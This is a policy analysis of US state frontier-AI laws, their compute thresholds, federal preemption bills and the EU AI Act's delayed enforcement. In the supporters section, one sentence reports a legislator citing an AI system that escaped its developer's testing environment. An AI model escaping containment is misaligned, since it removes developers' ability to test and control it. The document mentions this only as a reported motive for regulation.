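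The 10^26 figure predates all three laws. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same number and almost the same phrase. When California adopted the threshold, observers expected it to cover more companies every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of "scope creep" as computing power grew.

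In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reported the company's figures on pretraining. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the laws. The main reason is better algorithms, which get more capability from each operation. The laws' broad way of counting does not change the result, because the figure also includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

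Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, and a commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may still exceed the threshold. One such model is enough in California and New York, because their definition covers anyone who "has trained" one. Illinois changed the wording to "trains", so a company that stopped building models above the threshold might eventually no longer count as a frontier developer there.

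But most of the duties apply only to models above the compute threshold. If the company in the Monday incident had used 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 9 × 10^25 would be below the threshold, and the company would not have to report the incident in any state, however capable the model was. California and Illinois would encourage it to report voluntarily. The company would also have had no duty to publish a transparency report when it released the model, or to cover the model in its safety framework.

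California's whistleblower section is an exception because it defines catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model. An employee at a frontier developer could therefore report a danger from a model below the threshold and still have legal protection. Illinois copied most of that section but limited it to frontier models.

New York also dropped its coverage of models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Under the original text, a model distilled from a frontier model could itself count as a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. None of the current laws mentions distillation.

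The figures so far come from one company and do not show how many of other developers' models fall below the threshold. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Regulators who relied on such estimates could have wrongly believed that the laws covered some models.

### How each state can update its definition

California legislators expected SB 53's threshold to become outdated. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with a yearly review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but only the legislature can change them.

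New York and Illinois will review their laws later than California. New York's office must publish a yearly report with any recommended changes to the law starting in January 2028, and Illinois's agency must do the same starting in January 2029. New York's office can write rules and add reporting duties sooner, but it probably cannot extend them to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because the statute applies only to frontier models. If California's legislature changed its threshold in 2027, the new one would normally apply from January 2028, about when New York received its first official recommendations.

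In choosing a replacement, the department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A company can predict how much computing power it will use because it plans its training runs, but Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that outsiders cannot easily verify the amount. Tests of a model's capabilities measure danger more directly, but a company learns the result only after training.

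Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training, would not solve the problem either. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies use it to help set common limits on development. Kaplan answered that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities.

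A simpler change would be to apply the duties to every general-purpose model from a large frontier developer, or to lower the compute threshold for those companies alone. The revenue test already exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, so legislators could widen coverage without burdening start-ups. Large companies would have to document many minor models, so legislators might need to exempt those that add little risk.

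### The patchwork complaint

Law firms described the Illinois statute in opposite ways. Levi and colleagues said it added to an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the three states had set a de facto national compliance standard, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called the result essentially a national framework. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, similarly reported that Illinois had built on the other two laws to create a state-led national standard.

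A frontier developer can write one framework, one transparency report and one incident report, and send them to several offices. None of the laws forbids what another requires, unlike the old state rules on email subject lines. By 2028 the largest added cost will probably be the audit, which only Illinois requires.

Small differences in wording could still matter. California requires a framework that describes how a company "approaches" each topic, while New York's must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" it, so a general statement might satisfy California's attorney general but not New York's. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable. Companies will have to write for the strictest regulator, which is a manageable burden for firms with revenue above $500 million.

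California and Illinois have accepted part of the case for uniformity by restricting local rules that could create the kind of variation companies complain about nationally. California's SB 53 overrides city and county laws adopted from 2025 onwards on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

The complaint about inconsistent state laws applies more to laws on automated decisions, where Colorado and California use different tests for the same hiring software. The three frontier laws are nearly identical, so they provide little evidence about which rules work. That is a drawback if states are useful because they try different things. Illinois's audits are the main experiment among the three laws.

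The state laws may also diverge again. In November 2026 California's governor announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight, which would go beyond SB 53's reliance on companies' own commitments (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A New York State Senate bill would add third-party verification, bringing that state closer to Illinois. Virginia has ordered a study of licensed private verifiers, an approach that SB 813 proposed for California.

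The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate proposal introduced in February, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could have met the publication requirements by agreeing to follow EU safety rules or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. SB 315 contains no such shield and leaves duties under other laws in place.

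## Federal bills that would replace the state frontier laws

California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier laws when no federal equivalent existed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have since proposed a federal law. They have published two full texts, and in November 2026 Trahan outlined a third version. All three versions would impose duties similar to the states', but they differ in how they would affect state law.

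### Three versions in six months

The first version, the Great American AI Act, is a discussion draft, which sponsors publish to collect comments before they introduce a bill. Obernolte and Trahan released it on 4 June 2026. It covers frontier models as well as subjects from school curriculums to data centre cooling. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would bar states from "establishing, continuing in effect, or enforcing" any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. The ban would end three years after enactment, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

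On 23 July the sponsors introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 9 provides that no state may "adopt or enforce" any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and the reporting of safety incidents. The preemption is much narrower than the draft's, but it has no end date.

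Trahan's November outline replaces the ceiling with a floor, so states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. Because the outline is not bill text that a court could interpret, the comparison below covers only the other two versions.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws affected | Laws "specifically regulating" AI model development | "New" duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
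| State laws already in force | Displaced | Unclear |
| End of preemption | Three years after enactment | None |
| "Large" frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Over the previous 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside review | A licensed verifier for every large developer | A yearly audit for large developers, and a licensed verifier as well for "very large" ones |
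| Whistleblower protection | For reports of breaches of federal AI law | None |

The FRONTIER Act would also give the Secretary of Commerce power to suspend work on a model, or its release, when it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one, which the Secretary could renew, 90 days. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on that ground only through these orders, so they could not cite an imminent catastrophic risk to repeat June's export controls.

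### Whether "new" spares existing state laws

The draft's phrase "continuing in effect" almost certainly covers existing laws, so the Californian, New York and Illinois laws would lose their force for three years if Congress passed the draft. State law normally stays on the books while federal law displaces it, so the old duties would probably return when the three years ended. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) defends the end date as a way of forcing Congress to stay engaged. Developers would still have to plan for the ban either ending or being renewed, since nobody could know in advance which would happen.

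The FRONTIER Act leaves out "continuing in effect" and adds the word "new" without defining it. "New" most naturally refers to obligations a state creates after the federal Act becomes law. California's SB 53, which has bound developers since January 2026, would then stand. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, also describes the bill as barring states from "passing new laws". The change of wording between June and July supports that reading, because sponsors who wanted to remove existing laws already had a phrase that did so.

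However, the sponsors seem to have meant the clause to cover existing laws too. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says the clause "is aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its three examples. Governors had signed all three before the sponsors introduced the bill, so if "new" spares existing laws, the clause reaches none of them. The ban on enforcing as well as adopting state laws also fits the broader reading, though it could apply only to the enforcement of laws adopted in violation of the clause.

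Third, "new" might mean additional to the federal duties, so that a state could enforce a rule that matched the federal one but not a rule that went further. This reading would reconcile the text with the summary fairly well and would resemble the "in addition to, or different than" clauses in older statutes. But Congress has used that phrase many times, and a court might ask why Congress did not use it here.

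A summary from one sponsor's office does not bind a judge, and the Supreme Court now gives such material little weight against a statute's words, which favours the states. But a developer would not know whether the state laws still applied until a court ruled, and in the meantime would have to decide whether to keep reporting to California. The sponsors could settle the question by naming the three laws or giving a cut-off date.

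Even if the federal Act were read to spare existing state laws, states could not expand them. New York's new office can add reporting duties by regulation, but any it added after the Act passed would count as new. California's legislature could not lower the computing threshold, since that would put duties on developers who had none. Illinois is a harder case because Pritzker signed its audit requirement in July 2026, but it does not bind anyone until January 2028. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in 2027, a developer could argue that the audit duty was new because it began to apply after the Act passed, and Illinois would answer that its law came first.

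### How long an interim gap could last

Section 9 has no start date, and federal courts treat a statute without one as taking effect on the day it becomes law. Preemption would therefore begin at enactment, while many of the federal duties would begin later. The draft's three-year period also runs from enactment. Neither version has a condition like the one in the vehicle-safety statute.

The size of the gap depends on the duty. Suppose the president signs the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027 and courts decide that it displaces the existing state laws.

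| Duty | Federal duty begins | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report when a model is released | 1 March 2027 | None |
| Incident report within 72 hours | 28 August 2027, when the reporting channel is due | 180 days |
| Regular summaries of risk from internal use | 28 August 2027 | 180 days |
| Published safety framework | 1 March 2028 | One year |
| Yearly compliance audit | 1 March 2028 | Two months, since Illinois's audits start on 1 January 2028 |

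A developer that discovered in May 2027 that its model weights had been stolen would therefore have no specific duty to tell any government, unless the theft created an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It would then have to alert the police within 24 hours, a duty that does not depend on a reporting channel. The Secretary's emergency power would also apply from the first day, so for six months the government could halt a dangerous model but could not count on the developer to report it.

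These figures assume that officials meet every deadline. The bill gives most of the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post it creates in one line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations, after public notice and comment, and to set up two reporting channels. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the agency in charge, but the FRONTIER Act authorises no funding beyond registration fees. Colorado's attorney general, whose office already existed, had not finished a smaller set of AI rules about 200 days after Polis signed the law. If the Under Secretary were as late as the Department of Agriculture was with food labels, the gap in incident reporting would grow from 180 days to 325.

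The bill requires safety frameworks within a year of enactment, even if the regulations on their contents are not ready. In that case, developers would write them without knowing the minimum requirements, much as Colorado companies prepared without final rules. Very large developers would have longer to hire a licensed verifier, because their one-year deadline would start only when the Under Secretary first licensed a firm with capacity. If that happened on the last day of the 180-day period, the duty could not take effect before August 2028.

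States could also lose their enforcement role for a time. Both versions let state attorneys general opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers that break the federal rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, they opt in through regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, with no deadline. Until those regulations exist, states could be unable to enforce either their own rules or the federal ones.

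The draft has much the same gap, and its wording on existing laws makes the gap more certain. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would give large developers a year to publish a framework, so no framework duty would apply during the first of the three years of preemption. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to set up its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and three more months to appoint a director. That could leave the director about a month to open the reporting channel by day 180. The section creating the centre would expire after three years, along with the preemption.

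If the word "new" in the FRONTIER Act excludes existing state laws, the Act would leave no gap, but developers would have to file overlapping reports with the federal government and the states. California's and New York's offices could choose to accept the federal report in place of the ones they require.

### Where development ends and deployment begins

The draft would preempt state regulation of model development, meaning what a developer does before deployment. This includes choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and testing whether it is safe to release. States could still regulate what happens afterwards, such as how a company offers or uses the finished product.

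Many state laws cross that line. Suppose a state forbids companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm. The law appears to regulate deployment because it concerns a product that people already use. One company can comply by adding a filter that blocks harmful replies. Another finds that filters miss too many of them and must retrain the model, so for that company the same law affects development.

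Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argued that courts would look at a state law's effect. CAN-SPAM preempts laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so the test is what the state law says on its face. The phrase "specifically regulating" puts less emphasis on express wording. Bullock also pointed to energy, clean-air, meat-inspection and trucking statutes, under which courts have refused to let states avoid preemption through careful drafting. A law that companies could realistically obey only by changing how they train models would probably be preempted, even if it claimed to regulate deployment. Bullock accepted that the comparison is imperfect because those statutes have broader preemption clauses.

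On this reading, the draft would reach well beyond the three frontier laws. Bullock thought it would almost certainly preempt:

- Texas's AI law, which among other things forbids developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes;
- California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data;
- Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions;
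- some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions.

Bullock was less sure about state laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. These laws apply to companies that operate chatbots, but some operators could comply only by changing how a model is trained.

Colorado may not belong on the list. Most of its law's duties fall on deployers, who can post a notice or arrange a human review without changing the model. Preemption usually removes only the conflicting part of a statute, so the duties on developers would be at greater risk than the law's other duties.

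Others expected a smaller effect. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, the three frontier laws could be preempted, but many state laws would remain unaffected, including those on companion bots and commercial chatbots. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* said the draft would largely preserve state authority over deployment and consumer applications. Trahan's office said in the FAQ that the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and preempt AB 2013 and part of California's SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video.

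Trahan's list is shorter than Bullock's, but it still includes laws with no equivalent federal duty. Voluntary federal standards would replace mandatory watermarks, and only frontier developers would have to publish information about their models. For the smaller developers that AB 2013 covers, this would leave a three-year gap even if every federal agency worked on time.

The text's exemption for post-deployment activities supports the narrower reading, and "specifically" must limit the clause somehow. But Bullock's reading is safer for a state legislator to plan around, given how courts have treated similar clauses. The functional test would also be hard to apply to AI, because its outcome could change with the technology. If filters improved, a chatbot law that once required retraining would no longer require it. Developers also update models while people are using them, so a rule about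 a live product can affect the training of its next version.

The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem by listing three subjects on which it would displace state law, instead of dividing development from deployment. AB 2013, the Texas law and Colorado's rules are not about catastrophic risk, so they would survive. The bill also expressly protects state laws on harm to children from AI systems. It protects laws on the use of AI too, but only if they put no substantive obligations on developers over training, evaluation or release, so part of the older distinction remains. The Act would displace a law outside that protection only if the law fell within one of the three subjects.

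The FRONTIER Act's list of preempted subjects leaves out direct safety standards. The Act would stop a state from requiring a developer to get a certificate or other approval before releasing a model, but a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models is not disclosure, auditing or reporting. New York dropped such a ban from its original RAISE Act, and the FRONTIER Act might allow it. Developers would argue that implied preemption bars the ban because it obstructs the federal scheme. Still, a bill meant to create one national standard could push states from paperwork requirements towards stricter rules.

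### One developer under four sets of definitions

The texts use the same words for different groups of companies. For example, a developer might have earned $300 million last year, spent $1.5 billion on AI development over the past three years, and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 computing operations.

| Rules | Status | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| State frontier laws | Frontier developer, but not "large" because revenue is below $500 million | Must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but faces no civil penalty for failing to; owes no framework or audit |
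| June draft | Frontier developer, since revenue is above $50 million, but not "large" | Same basic duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | "Large" frontier developer, since it passes both the revenue and spending tests | Must also publish a framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
| EU AI Act | Model presumed to pose "systemic risk", since training exceeded 10^25 operations | Heavier duties on testing, risk and security if the company sells the model in the EU, whatever its revenue |

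The FRONTIER Act would be the strictest American regime for this company. Its spending test covers well-funded developers that have little revenue yet, which the states' revenue test misses. But a company with $600 million of revenue last year and $800 million of AI development spending over three years would count as large under the state laws and the June draft, and not under the FRONTIER Act. If the Act displaced the state laws, no government in the United States would require that company to publish a safety framework, even after the federal rules were ready.

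The state and federal tests also apply at different times. Under state law, a company's status normally changes in January. The FRONTIER Act looks back 36 months from the first day of every month, so a company could become large in June. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework, or until the Act's first anniversary if that came later.

Training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations would use nine times the European threshold but fall below every American one. The Under Secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds to keep up with progress but could not lower them. Kaplan reported that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, so a threshold that can only rise may miss more of the important models each year. States could not add duties for the missed models, because the Act's ban on new state duties protects anyone who builds an AI model of any size, even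 though the Act's own duties fall on frontier developers.

In other respects the federal text would cover more incidents than state law does. It would count unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control as incidents even if nobody died or was injured. That would close part of the gap that critics saw in SB 53 after the hack involving OpenAI.

### Supporters and opponents

The FRONTIER Act's three Republican and three Democratic sponsors stress different things. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte promised developers clear rules, and Trahan promised a "single, clear national standard". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, emphasised relief for smaller companies. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a recent case of an AI system escaping its developer's testing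 environment. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said the bill was "not perfect" but could pass.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the June draft. One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock wrote that most of the AI safety community would support the draft or drop its opposition if it clearly displaced only the state frontier laws that its federal rules replaced.

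The July bill came much closer to that exchange, and some critics changed their position. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its narrower preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* agreed that the bill was better but objected to the remaining preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel. That lack may matter less while California's whistleblower protections stand. They would probably survive because they concern retaliation against employees, which is outside the bill's three subjects.

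State officials resisted the earlier and broader attempts at preemption, and 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress about the defence bill. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, these bills would give states a share in enforcing federal rules, which Trahan's office presents as a partnership between the two levels of government. In return, states would lose the power to write the rules themselves. States showed no sign of waiting for Congress, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warnings.

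House Democrats were divided over the draft. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that their Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between those who favoured compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. The commission was already considering what the party should do if Democrats won a majority in November, which gave its members a reason to wait.

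### Prospects after January 2027

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after that. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's larger risks before the midterm elections. Democrats then won both houses. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes before 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House where Democrats control the committees.

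The change strengthens Trahan's position and weakens the case for a ceiling. Without a federal law, the state laws remain, and New York's duties and Illinois's first duties begin on 1 January, two days before the new Congress meets. Democrats who like those laws lose nothing by waiting, while developers who want one standard must offer them something. Hills described this bargaining position, in which business has to ask Congress to act.

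Democrats cannot pass a law alone, however. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto them. A floor is hard to reconcile with Trump's March framework, which asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. When Republicans controlled both houses, Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would still require a bipartisan compromise. After the elections, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature.

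The most likely compromise may be a narrow ceiling like the one in the FRONTIER Act, with an end date and a clear rule for existing laws. A floor would satisfy more Democrats, but it would remove the single standard that attracted Republican sponsors and some companies. Either side could also prefer no law to the other's version, as happened with preemption in 2025.

### Deciding which law is "more protective"

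A federal floor would remove most of the interim gap, because stricter state laws would stay in force while federal officials wrote their rules. It would also let California lower its computing threshold. But someone would have to decide whether a state law was stricter, and existing federal statutes provide for that decision in different ways.

The electronic payments statute gives the decision to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which can act on its own initiative or when a state or bank asks. A bank that relies in good faith on a ruling against a state law is not liable under that law, even if the bureau later reverses the ruling. Federal health-privacy regulations instead define when a state law is "more stringent" and leave companies and courts to apply the definition. Under the Clean Air Act, California judges whether its vehicle standards are, taken together, at least as protective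 as the federal ones, but it needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency, which can refuse only on limited grounds. In 2025, Congress passed resolutions cancelling several of these waivers.

Congress could let the Commerce Department decide which state AI laws would survive, but Trump ordered that same department to list "onerous" state AI laws. Courts would be more independent, but they are slow. Marketers waited more than five years for rulings on which state spam claims survived CAN-SPAM. A definition in the statute would help both the department and the courts, if Congress could write one.

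Deciding whether a state law is stricter than a federal one would be difficult because it can be stricter in some ways and weaker in others. Compared with the FRONTIER Act, California's SB 53 allows more time to report an incident and covers fewer incidents, but it protects whistleblowers. The result of comparing the two laws as a whole would depend on how much weight each part received. Comparing them duty by duty would be simpler. California's whistleblower section would stand, and its reporting rule would add little to the federal one.

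The meaning of "protective" is also open to dispute. Suppose California required three months of outside testing before the release of any frontier model. A developer could argue that the delay kept a tool for finding security flaws away from hospitals that needed it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model is adequately safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a state rule that reduced the risk could still fail if it reduced the benefits by more. A floor based only on whether the state rule lowered the risk of catastrophe would be easier to apply and more favourable to the states.

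Congress would also have to decide whether a state law applies before a court or agency rules on it. If the law stood until it was found weaker than the federal one, a stricter state law would stay in force during a slow review. If the state needed approval first, as California does for its vehicle emission standards, each month of delay would lengthen the gap before its law took effect.

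## The EU AI Act: postponed deadlines and late national regulators

The European Union has a single AI law that binds companies across its whole territory, which Congress has yet to pass for the United States. The AI Act's duties start in stages over several years. But many of the 27 member states, which do most of the enforcing, had no working regulator when the main stage began on 2 August 2026. The EU had also postponed the Act's most demanding duties, in a regulation it published nine days before they were due to start.

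### What applies when, and who enforces it

| Date | What starts | Change made in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring and manipulative AI | None |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models; deadline for states to name authorities | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes; Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models | None |
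| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without consent; machine-readable marks on the output of generators already on sale | Bans added; marks delayed four months |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply; every state must have a regulatory sandbox | Sandboxes delayed a year |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring, credit and policing | Delayed 16 months |
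| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | Delayed a year |

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the duties on general-purpose models, such as GPT or Gemini, which can perform a wide range of tasks. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on most AI systems, the finished products that people use. They can demand documents and source code, order corrections and impose fines. Each member state also needs a notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that certify some high-risk systems before sale. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) notes researchers' concern that this mostly decentralised design could lead to uneven enforcement.

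The timetable created periods in which companies had duties but nobody could punish a breach. Developers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The first bans had applied for eighteen months when the Commission announced that their enforcement would begin on 2 August 2026, according to *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026).

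### The missed deadline for naming authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule one week before that date. In March 2026 Marcelin found that the European Commission's list of single points of contact, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, had entries for only eight of the 27 states. A single point of contact is the authority that represents a state's AI regulators to the public, the Commission and other governments. Three of the eight entries on the list (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) still awaited a final national decision.

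The list understated progress because the Commission had not yet recorded some states' laws. Finland, for example, had no entry, although its law on supervising AI had been in force since January 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, keeps a fuller count. On 17 June 2026, its tracker listed nine states that had named both kinds of authority and twelve that had made partial progress, such as publishing a bill or naming one authority. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed none.

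Germany's law took effect on 29 July, bringing the number of complete states to at least ten and leaving eleven partial. Others may have finished since. Poland's lower house had passed its bill on 11 June, and the upper house had yet to vote. In September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counted 72 regulators with a role under the Act in the EU and three neighbouring countries, and classed Bulgaria as the only EU state without a defined structure. The count doesn't show how many appointments were finished. It listed lead bodies for Austria, Belgium and Estonia, none of which had formally appointed one as of June, and twelve of the 72 entries lacked a primary source.

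Even a state that has named its authorities may not have given them the powers they need. The institute's tracker lists Denmark as complete because a 2025 law named three authorities. Yet four days after the transparency duties began, the responsible Danish ministry said it was still working out which authorities would supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The previous government had introduced a bill on supervision, but it lapsed with the March election. The 2025 law probably covers only the rules that applied first, and the lapsed bill would probably have covered the rest.

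The result drew criticism from opposite sides. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry said that companies cannot postpone their compliance until the next parliamentary year and should have an authority that can advise them.

### Ireland, Germany and Spain

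In 2025 Ireland named fifteen existing regulators as market surveillance authorities, so that each would supervise AI in the field it already knew, and made a government minister the single point of contact. Its designations therefore counted as complete in June 2026, but it still lacked much of what it needed for enforcement. Oireachtas' *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), written for members of the Irish parliament, explains that the new bill would add a central office, a system for deciding cases and criminal penalties.

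Parliament passed the Irish bill without amendment, and the president signed it on 21 July, twelve days before the main stage of the AI Act. The government then appointed Paul Byrne to lead the new, independent AI Office of Ireland, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). The Irish Act's provisions take effect only on dates the minister sets by order, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026). The regulator could therefore have a chief executive before all of its powers were in force.

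Germany gave most of the work to its main authority, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecoms, energy and other networks. The cabinet adopted the bill in February 2026, six months after the EU deadline, and the two chambers approved it in June and July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). The law took effect four days before the transparency duties. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it became the market surveillance authority, single point of contact and complaints office that day.

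Germany's federal structure complicated the plan. In *Empfehlungen, 97/1/26* (2026), committees of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the sixteen states (Länder), proposed that the federal agency handle surveillance for the first twelve months and that there be authorities at state level. The final amendments, in the Bundesrat's *Drucksache 375/26* (2026), provide for a joint committee of the federal government and the Länder to coordinate the several surveillance authorities that the law recognises, so a company may still deal with more than one.

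Spain set up its regulator, the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency, in 2023, a year before the EU adopted the Act. It later made the agency the single point of contact and a surveillance authority alongside sectoral regulators. But in June 2026 the law to complete the system, including the choice of a notifying authority, was still a draft. The agency had three years to recruit and learn, far longer than a regulator created days before a deadline.

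In August 2026, Germany had the clearest arrangement of the three countries for people with complaints and companies with questions, although it was the last to name an authority. Its law created the office and gave it its powers at the same time. Ireland and Spain named their authorities much earlier but equipped them in a separate step. The Commission's list records only whether a country has named an authority.

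### The postponement

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators separated the AI amendments from the rest of the package so that they could become law before 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council adopted the amendments as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the EU published on 24 July and which entered into force three days later.

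Until then the old date remained the law, so cautious companies had to keep preparing for August. Companies that had counted on the postponement avoided the rush. But the duties have barely changed, so companies that prepared early can still use most of their work, unlike those that built risk programmes for Colorado's 2024 law. White & Case said the extra time did not materially reduce what businesses must do.

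The regulation's recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, give two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, and member states were late in setting up their authorities. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirement. Without a standard, it must decide for itself what, for example, adequate accuracy means. According to the recitals, the late standards and authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and keeping the August 2026 date risked a significant increase in costs.

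The opposition began before the Commission published its proposal. In a letter that the digital rights group epicenter.works released, 31 organisations said they were "highly concerned" that almost no member state had fulfilled its obligations. They wanted the Commission to make governments act, and warned that each further delay would weaken people's rights and the Act's credibility. Their objection is strong because the governments that missed the deadline helped to create a reason for delaying duties they would have had to enforce. The delay means that people such as job applicants and borrowers wait longer for protection.

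Late standards are a stronger argument for postponement than late authorities. Without common standards, 27 national authorities could interpret the same requirement differently, which harmonisation is meant to prevent. Missing authorities affect the transparency duties just as much, yet legislators kept those duties on schedule. One defence of this difference is that a company can label a chatbot without a technical standard or a regulator's help, but can hardly certify a medical device that way.

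Several duties kept their original dates. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) notes that the amendments did not suspend the existing bans or the duties on general-purpose models. The main exception in the transparency rules is the duty to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text. Generators on sale before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply at once.

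### Whether the support will arrive in time

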